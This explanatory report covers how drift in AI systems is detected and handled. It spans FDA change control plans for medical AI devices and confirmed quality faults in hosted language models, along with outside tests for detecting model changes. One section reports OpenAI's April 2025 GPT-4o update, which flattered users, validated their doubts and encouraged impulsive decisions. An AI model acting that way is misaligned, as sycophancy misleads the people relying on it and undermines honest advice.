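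A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) can remove much of that delay. When the developer applies to sell the device, it describes future updates and the tests each must pass, and the FDA authorises the plan together with the device. Suppose 100 hospitals each see five septic patients a month, and the tool's sensitivity falls from 80% to 65%, so it misses 75 more patients a month. If a plan lets the developer release a repair two months after finding the decline instead of nine, the tool catches about 525 patients it would otherwise have missed. But the developer can't use the plan to repair the tool until someone finds the decline.

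### Section 515C and the FDA's guidance

The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section (21 U.S.C. § 360e–4), a developer needs no new application for a change consistent with an authorised plan.

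The FDA may authorise a plan only if the device "remains safe and effective without any change", so a developer can't sell an inadequate tool and promise to improve it later. This condition suits planned improvements better than repairs, because a developer that says its model will need regular retraining to stay accurate comes close to admitting that the device won't remain effective without changes. The FDA doesn't seem to read the law that strictly, since it accepts updates meant to maintain performance as well as those meant to improve it.

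The FDA recommends what to put in a plan in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it reissued under the same title in August 2025 (FDA, 2025). Like other FDA guidance, it doesn't bind developers. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a review that covers the 2025 version, lists the same three parts of a plan and warns that a plan is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning".

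### The three parts of a plan

The first part of a predetermined change control plan, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends that developers include only a limited number of specific changes that they can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting data from new equipment, and improving performance for a subgroup of the patients the device already covers. A new medical purpose would normally need a new application.

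The developer also states how often it expects to make updates, whether they will be automatic, and whether every hospital will get the same version. A plan can allow different versions at different hospitals, which would suit drift at a single site, but the developer must describe the local conditions that would justify them. In the United States, such a plan might have covered the new threshold that the Scottish breast-screening tool needed after the mammography machines' software update. The plan would have sped up the repair, but someone would still have had to notice the jump in recalls.

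The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the developer will make and test each change. It has four components:

- **Data management:** how the developer will collect new cases, establish the ground truth and keep the test cases away from the people training the model.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what prompts the developer to retrain it.
- **Performance evaluation:** which measures the developer will use, how many cases it will test and what results the update must achieve.
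- **Update procedure:** how the developer will install the update, tell users about it and monitor the device afterwards.

The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. The comparison with the original prevents small declines from adding up unnoticed. If each update only had to come within three percentage points of the one before it, five updates could lower sensitivity from 80% to 65% even though each passed the comparison.

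Old test cases can't reveal a decline in performance among current patients, so the FDA also wants the protocol to explain how newer data will supplement or replace older data. This is meant to ensure that the results represent the patients and standard of care at the time of testing.

The third part, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks, including the risk of bias, of each change and of all the changes together. For example, retraining a sepsis tool to raise fewer false alarms could make it miss more cases. The developer would describe that risk and identify the sensitivity test that controls it.

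### One of the FDA's examples, from trigger to release

One of the six hypothetical devices in the guidance is intensive care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and oxygen levels, and sounds an alarm when a patient is becoming unstable. The developer wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms without losing much sensitivity. The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the plan allows it to fall by at most three percentage points.

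The developer collects the new data, retrains the model as the protocol prescribes, and tests it on separate cases. The false-alarm rate must fall significantly, and the developer must show statistically that sensitivity is still above 87%. Suppose the new version catches 89% of unstable patients. It meets the sensitivity requirement if the margin of error puts the true figure between 87.5% and 90.5%, but not if the developer tested fewer patients and the range is 84% to 94%, because the true figure could then be below 87%. This is called a non-inferiority test, and it makes the developer responsible for testing enough patients.

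If the new version passes, the developer updates the labelling, tells users, documents the change in its quality system and releases the update without applying to the FDA again.

In a variation on the example, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The developer would have to submit a new application before advertising this ability, because the plan contains no methods for testing predictions.

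In each of the FDA's six examples, the developer wants to improve the device or add to it, such as by reducing false alarms, supporting more smartphones or detecting possible cancers faster. None begins with a device getting worse, so developers can't use them as a model for handling drift. But the FDA wrote the examples to show which changes a plan covers, so they are only weak evidence of what it expects developers to monitor.

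### When an update fails its tests

The FDA wants every protocol to state that the developer will record any update failure it can't resolve and will not release that update. The developer may test again if it finds that the failure's cause was unrelated to the plan.

A developer also can't change the test to get the result it wants. In another of the FDA's examples, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings has to establish the right answer by a different method from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new application even though the plan lists the update. Departing from an authorised plan would generally make the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", which would allow the FDA to seize it or seek a court order against its sale.

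These rules protect patients from a bad update, but they leave the old version in use. That is fine if the developer was trying to improve a tool that still worked well, but if it was trying to repair a decline, hospitals are left with the version whose performance has declined. The FDA asks developers how they would respond to unexpected performance problems and whether they could return to an earlier version. Going back would undo a bad update but wouldn't help if the patients had changed. In its guidance, the FDA sets no deadline for another attempt and doesn't ask developers to tell hospitals that a repair has failed.

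### What users learn about updates

The labelling of a device with a plan should state that the device uses machine learning and that updates may change its performance, its inputs or how people use it. After an update, the FDA recommends that the labelling describe the change, the data supporting it and the device's current performance. The developer should also tell users about any known problems that the update fixed.

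The FDA suggests that developers consider letting users read the new labelling before they install or decline an update. Developers might also rerun past patients' data through the new version and tell users if the results differ enough to matter clinically.

These notices would give a hospital that monitors its own tools the update dates it needs to judge each version separately. But most come only with an update. A hospital whose tool has been getting worse for a year might hear about it only when the developer has a fix ready, or never if the developer doesn't make one.

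### Whether a plan requires monitoring

A predetermined change control plan mainly governs what a developer may do once it has decided to update a device. The FDA encourages developers to monitor for drift, but having a plan doesn't automatically require them to.

| Element | Status | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Having a plan | Optional | A developer can apply for each significant change instead |
| Following the protocol when using the plan | Required | A significant change made any other way will probably need a new application |
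| Naming what will prompt retraining | Recommended | Drift is one example; a fixed schedule or a certain amount of new data are others |
| Monitoring performance in real use | Recommended | The developer should describe its monitoring or explain why it isn't needed |
| Reporting that the device isn't working as intended | Required only if the FDA makes it a condition | Section 515C allows the FDA to include this in a plan |
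| A standard measure, frequency of checks or size of decline | Absent | The developer proposes its own |
| Updating the device after finding drift | Absent | Choosing not to make a planned change doesn't breach the plan |

The best evidence that the FDA expects monitoring is its statement that it "anticipates that manufacturers will monitor" safety and effectiveness as they make updates under a plan. In an appendix, it asks whether the developer has a risk-based plan to monitor performance in real use and, "if not, why is it not necessary?" A reviewer who finds the answer unconvincing can ask for changes before authorising the plan. The FDA therefore has some influence, but the result depends on the reviewer and the device.

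Manufacturers evidently wanted more detail on how to carry out surveillance under a plan. In *Final Guidance*, a January 2025 FDA webinar, an official said that comments on the draft had asked for clarification on this. The final version still leaves developers to choose their own methods. *From Bench to Bedside* describes the FDA's separate draft guidance on AI devices as covering monitoring plans to detect data drift. That guidance applies whether or not a device has a change control plan.

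A developer can make a firmer commitment in its own plan, such as promising to compare alerts with diagnoses every quarter and retrain the model if sensitivity falls below 75%. If sensitivity then fell to 70%, the developer would not depart from the plan by declining to retrain the model, though its general quality-system duties would still apply. It is less clear whether skipping the quarterly checks would depart from the plan. The FDA could argue that the developer had failed to follow the plan, while the developer could reply that it had chosen not to use it. The plan should therefore state that the checks are compulsory even if no update follows.

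The FDA could insist on such a commitment. Section 515C lets it require a plan to include performance requirements for updates, and notification "if the device does not function as intended pursuant to such plan". It could use the notification requirement to make a developer report when sensitivity at any hospital falls below a stated level. A developer might object that the words "pursuant to such plan" cover only failures that follow an update. The FDA would still have a stronger case than if it tried to add duties to devices already on sale, because the developer is asking for permission to make future changes and the FDA can attach conditions to that permission.

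Plans are optional, so if the FDA required expensive monitoring only from developers that have one, some developers would go without. Their repairs would then be slower, and the FDA would get no more monitoring from them.

A predetermined change control plan could reduce the need to look for drift. A developer with permission to retrain its model every January might correct a decline without ever measuring it. Patients would benefit, but hospitals wouldn't learn that the tool had performed badly in the autumn. Scheduled retraining also might not repair a fault in one hospital's data feed, which someone has to find and fix at the hospital.

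### An update that IMVARIA made under its plan

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a real update made under a predetermined change control plan. The device, IMVARIA's Fibresolve, analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The first version used only the scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can forcefully breathe out), and reverts to the first version if any of these is missing.

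IMVARIA made the update because it expected newer methods and additional data to improve results, not because performance had fallen. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The first version found 34 of the 83 and the second found 37, so sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%. Specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the tool correctly cleared, rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

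The plan didn't require an improvement. To pass the non-inferiority test, the new version had to be no more than ten percentage points worse than the old one, allowing for uncertainty. Sensitivity rose by an estimated 3.6 points, with a range from a loss of 1.2 to a gain of 9.1. If the new version had found three fewer patients instead of three more, the range would have run from a loss of 9.1 to a gain of 1.2, and the update would still have passed. A ten-point margin is generous for a tool that finds fewer than half the cases, although the new version also had to meet the minimum sensitivity and specificity set for the original.

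Testing both versions on the same patients is an efficient way to compare them, because any difference must come from the software. But rerunning old cases can't show whether the first version had drifted, and these cases came from registries and trials that enrolled patients between 2005 and 2018. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues mention continuous monitoring for drift as part of the framework but report no monitoring results.

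### How many devices have plans, and what the public can see

Few developers have predetermined change control plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2026) draws on a search of the FDA's databases for AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. The search found 794 devices, of which only 43 (5.4%) had an authorised plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Like most of these devices, Bayesian Health's sepsis tool had no plan when the FDA cleared it in April 2026.

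The researchers also found that public documents included a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a modification protocol for 83%, a plan for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. For 72%, they included all four. Among devices with a notification plan, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, 33% on notices in the software, 30% on direct correspondence and 18% on release notes. More than half (55%) used at least two of these methods. A doctor is probably more likely to see a notice on the screen than a revised instruction manual.

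None of the four elements shows whether the developer looks for drift. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review of FDA data up to April 2026, comes closer to showing this. It identifies 34 radiology AI devices with plans and scores their public summaries for completeness. The scores average 5 out of 8 and range from 0 to 8. The review reports that continuous performance monitoring and predefined drift triggers were absent from the summaries, although the reviewers credited one breast-imaging tool for mentioning that its developer would monitor clinical sites.

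The full plans may contain more, because developers can keep trade secrets and other confidential information out of the summaries. But a hospital choosing between two products can't tell from the summaries how large a decline would make either developer act. The review recommends that the FDA require standard public reporting of monitoring measures and triggers before it authorises a plan. This improvement would take little extra work for developers that already have triggers, since they would only have to publish them.

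Finding the devices with plans is harder than it should be. For 9 of the 34 radiology devices, the FDA's public database did not match the device's own summary, and the reviewers had to resolve the discrepancy by hand. Dabek and colleagues' count could therefore also be slightly wrong, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion that few devices have plans.

### Why so few developers have plans

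Uptake is probably low partly because most of the period that Dabek and colleagues studied came before the FDA finalised its guidance in December 2024. Of the 34 radiology devices with plans, 22 received clearance in 2025. FDA officials confirmed at the webinar that adding a plan to an older device would normally take a new application, so many developers may be waiting until they need to apply for some other reason.

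Some developers may not expect to need a predetermined change control plan. They can already make minor changes without a new application, and a company that doesn't intend to retrain its model has little reason to write a plan. Others may not know what they will want to change, and a plan covers only the updates it describes. A developer that later makes a significant change outside the plan needs a new application, which must include the plan again if the developer wants to keep it.

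The FDA's review may also discourage developers from proposing plans. When Quinn asked on an online forum how many AI devices had plans, an anonymous reply said that most of the writer's colleagues had seen the FDA narrow their plans so much that they gave up and would submit a special 510(k), a type of application for changes to a company's own device. This is weak evidence because it is one person's account of other people's experiences. However, it is consistent with the FDA's procedures, which allow the agency to authorise a device after the developer withdraws a plan with unresolved problems. If the FDA published how many developers withdrew proposed plans, it would be easier to judge how often this happens.

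Inexperience seems a less likely explanation, because Dabek and colleagues found that the process was generally accessible to manufacturers with different levels of experience. They concluded that "unidentified barriers" remained. One possible barrier is that a published drift trigger would give customers and injured patients a standard to hold the developer to. A developer that had promised to act when sensitivity fell below 75% would find it hard to defend doing nothing at 70%. No direct evidence shows that this worry keeps developers from having plans, but the worry could help explain why existing plans disclose so little about monitoring.

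If timing is the main cause, the share of newly authorised devices with plans should rise quickly in 2026 and 2027. If it stays near 5%, the more likely causes are the work involved, the FDA's review or a lack of interest in updating.

### Changes planned in advance in the EU

The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. A developer that substantially modifies a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, unless it defined the changes during the first assessment and recorded them in its technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed those definitions must be. The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no direct equivalent of a "substantial modification". Changes to devices instead go through the manufacturer's quality system and a notified body, an organisation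 that certifies devices. A developer could therefore satisfy the AI Act by planning an update in advance and still need the notified body's approval to release it.

The EU separates permission to update an AI system from the duty to monitor it. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules take effect, the monitoring duty in Article 72 will apply even to a developer that plans no changes. In the United States, a developer that chooses not to seek a predetermined change control plan doesn't have to answer the FDA's questions about how it would monitor the system under one.

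## Who noticed when hosted AI models got worse

In the best-documented cases of hosted AI models getting worse, users usually noticed the decline first, though the developer found the cause. A company that hosts its own model should find a decline easier to detect than a company that sells a sepsis tool to hospitals, because it receives every request, generates every answer and knows when it changed the software. It can also undo a change without a regulator's permission. Like other developers, it often can't tell whether the model's answers were right, because it seldom learns whether a user's code worked or a chatbot's advice was sound. Even so, hosted models are the most favourable test of the claim that developers are best placed to notice drift.

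### Anthropic's serving faults in August and September 2025

By late August 2025, software developers were posting examples of broken code and contradictory answers from Anthropic's Claude models on Reddit, X and YouTube. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some suspected that Anthropic was throttling the models or had quietly changed them. Anthropic traced the problem to three faults in the systems that run the models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes these faults, based on the company's postmortem.

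One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a set of notices on the company's status page, dates the fault from 5 August to 4 September. It affected a small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests at first, then more from 29 August, reaching 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

On 25 August Anthropic also misconfigured some servers that use Google's AI chips. This caused errors in text generation, so some answers contained odd characters or broken code. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

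The remaining fault came from a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally picking from the most likely candidates. The bug sometimes made it pick worse ones. Claude Haiku 3.5 had this problem for almost two weeks, and Anthropic's notices suggest that Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 had it too.

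Anthropic's internal checks did not catch the faults right away. The Decoder reports that the company identified them only after many users had complained. Each fault produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

An average score can also hide a fault that affects few requests. Suppose a model normally passes 80% of a set of test questions, and a fault cuts that to 40% for the requests it affects. If it affects 1% of requests, the overall pass rate falls to 79.6%. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, so the drop would be too small to notice. If it affects 16%, the pass rate falls to 73.6%. The same test would probably reveal that drop, but only if the company ran it while the fault was that widespread and through the same servers as its customers' requests.

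InfoQ also quotes Mike Hearn, who criticised an apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of code, in a comment on the forum Hacker News. He pointed out that Anthropic's test for the compiler bug only printed the outputs, so a person would have had to read them.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, quality checks in more places and better tools for investigating users' reports while protecting their privacy. The last promise suggests that privacy rules had limited what its engineers could see. A company that receives all its users' conversations may therefore have good reasons not to read them, which weakens one of the main arguments for relying on the developer to detect drift.

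The first detailed notice of the routing fault came on 9 September, five weeks after the fault began, and the postmortem followed on 17 September. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, notes in *Anthropic status* that Anthropic had disclosed one problem sooner, a 56.5-hour fault in Opus 4 and 4.1. That length fits the misconfiguration of 25 to 28 August.

### Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

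Six months later, users began complaining about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks but slightly less intelligent. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April. The company had measured the drop in intelligence before release but misjudged how much users would mind, so better monitoring would not have prevented the change.

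On 26 March, Anthropic tried to make it cheaper for users to resume a session after a break. The new code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, after an hour without activity. A bug made it delete reasoning on every later turn, so the model kept working while losing the record of why it had chosen its approach. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

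On 16 April, Anthropic added a length limit to the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives the model before the user's request. The model had to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of testing had shown no decline. Anthropic later ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and one test showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the limit on 20 April.

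Anthropic had started investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. Many staff used a different version of Claude Code from the public one. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated changes hid it from the engineers, who took more than a week to find and confirm its cause. Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 missed it.

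Some users measured the change themselves. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). She found that Claude had shifted from researching before editing code to editing straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms match the causes it found. A customer with good logs can therefore document a change in behaviour without access to the model.

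The improvements Anthropic promised in 2025 may have helped with the systems that run its models. It says it could immediately confirm that those systems were working properly, which it had not managed in August 2025. But the new faults were in the product, where its tests were still too narrow and users again provided the first evidence. The deletion bug lasted 15 days, half as long as the routing fault, but two cases are too few to show that detection got faster.

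Anthropic promised to have more staff use the exact public version, test every change to the system prompt on each model, and release risky changes gradually. These measures address the reasons it gave for missing the faults.

Anthropic published its explanation on 23 April, seven weeks after the first change. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) calls the episode silent degradation and argues that developers need information during an incident, not weeks later. That description is only partly right, because a message in the program had told users about the lower reasoning effort. Nobody had told them about the deletion bug, and they could reasonably have blamed their own instructions for the results.

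### OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI had evidence of a problem before it released an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the training signal that had limited flattery.

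Before release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were already working on related problems. The company weighed the favourable figures against a few testers' impressions and released the update.

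OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday it had concluded from early use, including user feedback, that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI responded much faster than Anthropic did to the routing fault, but its problem was also easier to see. Within two days the update had reached all ChatGPT users, about 500 million people a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company was already watching for reactions. The routing fault affected only a small percentage of requests for most of August.

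A monitor based on user ratings might have recorded the GPT-4o update as an improvement, because users' approval had contributed to the problem. OpenAI said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block future releases even when A/B results were good. That would give testers' impressions more weight, but the company would still have to decide how many testers had to be uneasy to block a release.

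### Codex and other disputed declines

Complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, grew around the launch of a new model on 15 September 2025. OpenAI's usage figures showed no immediate sign of a decline, but the company assigned a team to investigate. Tibo, who led the team, reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) that the team found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

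OpenAI found several small problems with Codex. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so the company removed it. Codex also became less accurate when it repeatedly summarised a long conversation to make room for more text. A bug that made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users had also connected Codex to more outside tools over time, and OpenAI recommended simpler setups because they did better in its tests.

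The most useful step may have been a better feedback form, which let engineers trace a complaint to the hardware that had produced the answer. Suppose users normally complain about 2% of sessions, and a faulty group of servers handles 1% of sessions and draws complaints about 20% of them. The overall complaint rate rises only from 2% to 2.18%, which could easily look like normal variation. Comparing the faulty group's 20% with the other servers' 2% makes the fault obvious, but only the company that runs the servers can sort complaints this way.

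*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which users of X received a version of xAI's chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Two were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update.

Complaints continued in 2026, often without a confirmed cause. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, some users said they had gone back to older models, and a reply asked for session numbers so that the company could investigate. The AI Downside's *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026), a collection of complaints from one week in September, describes users who thought that models had quietly got worse and that nobody could prove it.

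The table lists the faults that the companies confirmed.

| Fault | Who noticed first | How long it lasted | When the developer disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery, 2025 | Some OpenAI testers before release, then users and OpenAI | About 5 days | Within days; full explanation on 2 May |
| Claude requests sent to wrong servers, 2025 | Users | 30 days | 9 September; cause explained on 17 September |
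| Claude server misconfiguration, 2025 | Users | 3 days for Opus, 8 for Sonnet 4 | Opus part apparently before 9 September; cause explained on 17 September |
| Claude compiler bug, 2025 | Users | Almost 2 weeks | 9 September; cause explained on 17 September |
| Several small Codex faults, 2025 | Users | Start dates not published | 31 October, over 6 weeks after the new model's launch |
| Claude Code's lower reasoning effort, 2026 | Anthropic expected a slight loss; users found it worse | 34 days | Setting announced at release; explained on 23 April |
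| Claude Code's deleted reasoning, 2026 | Users | 15 days | 23 April |
| Claude Code's length limit, 2026 | Anthropic, while investigating users' complaints | 4 days | 23 April |

As with the clinical cases, developers may have caught other faults first without publishing anything, and faults that nobody noticed are missing too.

### Repeating a fixed set of tests

A customer can check a hosted model by sending it the same questions every day or month and scoring the answers. Researchers started doing this soon after the release of ChatGPT. *ChatLog* (2023), for example, recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks daily and monthly.

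In the best-known early comparison, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 improved on the same task.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), computer scientists at Princeton, found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost any ability. According to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023), they discovered that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", so a change in the model's usual answer looked like a large drop in accuracy. When they tested 500 composite numbers, the decline disappeared. The change was more like a new alert threshold on a sepsis tool than a loss of the tool's ability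 to rank patients.

The 84% and 51% presumably come from a later test that included both primes and composites, since a model that almost always answered "composite" would have scored close to zero on primes alone. Giving the same answer every time scores 50% on an equal mixture, so the June version did little better than that. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the fall to GPT-4 having become less likely to work through a problem step by step when asked. It might still have solved the problems with a different prompt.

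*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the Princeton critique of the study in AI as Normal Technology, distinguishes capability, what a model can do, from behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt. The distinction matters for judging AI progress, but less to a company whose software sends the same prompt thousands of times a day. If the answers to that prompt get worse, the company has a problem even if another prompt would work. James Zou, a co-author of the study, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

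Newer trackers test the product that people use. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes one that gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day. The tracker counts a change in a single day's pass rate as statistically significant only if it is at least about 13.8 percentage points. The threshold falls to 4.8 points with 350 tasks and 2.3 points with 1,400.

Such a tracker would probably have missed Anthropic's length limit. If the limit lowered the pass rate by three points, the tracker would have needed close to a month of results to detect the drop, but Anthropic withdrew the limit after four days. Running more tasks would help but would cost more. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues report that an earlier project, which tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost about $5 a day.

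### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

Another method tests whether a model has changed, without measuring how good its answers are. It compares two endpoints (the internet addresses at which companies serve models) or one endpoint at two times.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect many answers to the same prompts from each endpoint. They count the positions at which two answers contain the same token, and calculate

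D = (average matches within A) + (average matches within B) − 2 × (average matches between A and B).

If both endpoints serve the same model, an answer from A should resemble an answer from B about as much as it resembles another answer from A. If answers match at 20 positions on average in every comparison, D is 20 + 20 − 2 × 20 = 0. If answers from different endpoints match at only 15 positions on average, D is 20 + 20 − 2 × 15 = 10. To find out whether chance could explain that difference, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and counts how often D is at least 10.

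The test typically had a 77% chance of detecting changes such as quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money, using about ten answers to each of 25 prompts. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, whose original versions anyone can download. Eleven gave significantly different answers from the originals, and each check cost less than $1. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test on unofficial resellers of OpenAI's models. The answers one reseller sold as GPT-5's and GPT-4o-mini's differed detectably from those of the official versions.

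Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues made continuous checks much cheaper by using the log probabilities that some endpoints return for each likely next token. They sent the letter "x" once an hour and compared each day's average log probabilities with the next day's. At GPT-4.1's prices, this costs $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

Researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models that anyone can download. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details, though one of these, Nebius AI, added that it made changes regularly. The method requires probabilities that companies reported at 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models.

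*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of a model's answers. It uses prompts for which the two most likely tokens have almost equal probability, so that even a small change in the model can make one clearly more likely. For example, if five such prompts each produce either of two words with equal probability, and each is sent three times to an unchanged model, the chance that all three answers to one prompt agree is 1/4. The chance of agreement on all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%, so five unanimous results would be good evidence of a change.

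The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, a redirect of requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 a year per endpoint, although the researchers had selected cheap endpoints. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the start of the model's reasoning.

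These tests show that outsiders can sometimes prove a model has changed, though many users believe they can't. But a change may be an improvement or have no practical effect. One of the 37 suspected changes probably came from a superficial difference in how the software split text into tokens. A software firm could run the cheap test every hour and repeat its more expensive quality tests only when the cheap one detects a change.

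This combination would still have missed some of the documented faults. If a fault affects 1% of requests, a program that sends one request an hour will encounter it about once every four days. The Claude Code changes did not affect the API, which other companies' software uses to reach the model, so tests sent through the API could not have found them. Customers can only catch such faults by testing the same product their staff use.

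### Why complaints are useful and unreliable

Users find faults that tests miss because they try far more tasks than any test set contains, often in long sessions with unusual settings. For example, users leave sessions idle for an hour without anyone having to design a test for it. Users also know what they wanted, which gives them a rough ground truth that the developer lacks.

Users may also complain more about a model that has not changed. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and can reject both. The votes were cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed the same. The share of votes that rejected both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that people judged often in both 2023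 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

In 2024, however, the stronger model in each pair still won about the same share of the votes that picked a winner. The researchers explain the pattern with a threshold, r, that an answer must reach before a user accepts it. A user rejects both answers when the better one falls below r. If other models improve and r rises, the user will reject answers that once seemed good enough.

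The rise remained after Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, so harder questions don't seem to fully explain it. It also appeared among voters they could follow over time, so a change in who was voting can't explain all of it. However, they identified voters by internet address, which several people may share. The votes also came from a comparison site, where people may judge more critically than they do at work.

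Online mood is an even weaker measure of model quality. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, classified Reddit posts about AI systems. The share of negative posts about Anthropic's models fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27% in late 2025, a period that includes the three faults of August and September 2025. For OpenAI, the share rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, although its models became far more capable.

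A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a person at the keyboard can correct a bad answer immediately, while an automated system may pass it through several more tasks before anyone notices. As companies leave more work to AI agents, they will probably get fewer early complaints about each fault.

Developers could make complaints more reliable by comparing them with users' ratings of a model that has not changed. Chen and colleagues found that using a trend calculated from other models reduced the apparent decline in each fixed model from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A company could do something similar by giving a small, random share of users an older, fixed version without telling them which version they had. If ratings fell equally for both versions, the likely cause would be rising standards or harder tasks. If ratings fell only for the current version, the company would have good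 reason to look for a fault. The company would have to keep the old version's servers and surrounding software unchanged, because a fault in shared servers or software could affect both versions and make a real decline look like a change in users' standards.

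## What AI labs tell users when a model changes

A company whose software relies on a hosted model can compare the model's answers before and after a change if it knows when the change happened. How much warning it gets depends partly on the name its software uses to request the model. A pinned version is a name that should always return the same model, such as OpenAI's gpt-5-2025-08-07, which includes the release date. An alias is a name the lab can point to a newer model.

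### Fixed names and moving names

Google calls its fixed model names, such as gemini-3.5-flash, "stable". It recommends them for most products but promises only that the models behind them "usually don't change". Names that end in "latest", such as gemini-flash-latest, are aliases. When Google releases a new model of that type, even a preview, it switches the alias to that model, and it promises two weeks' notice by email.

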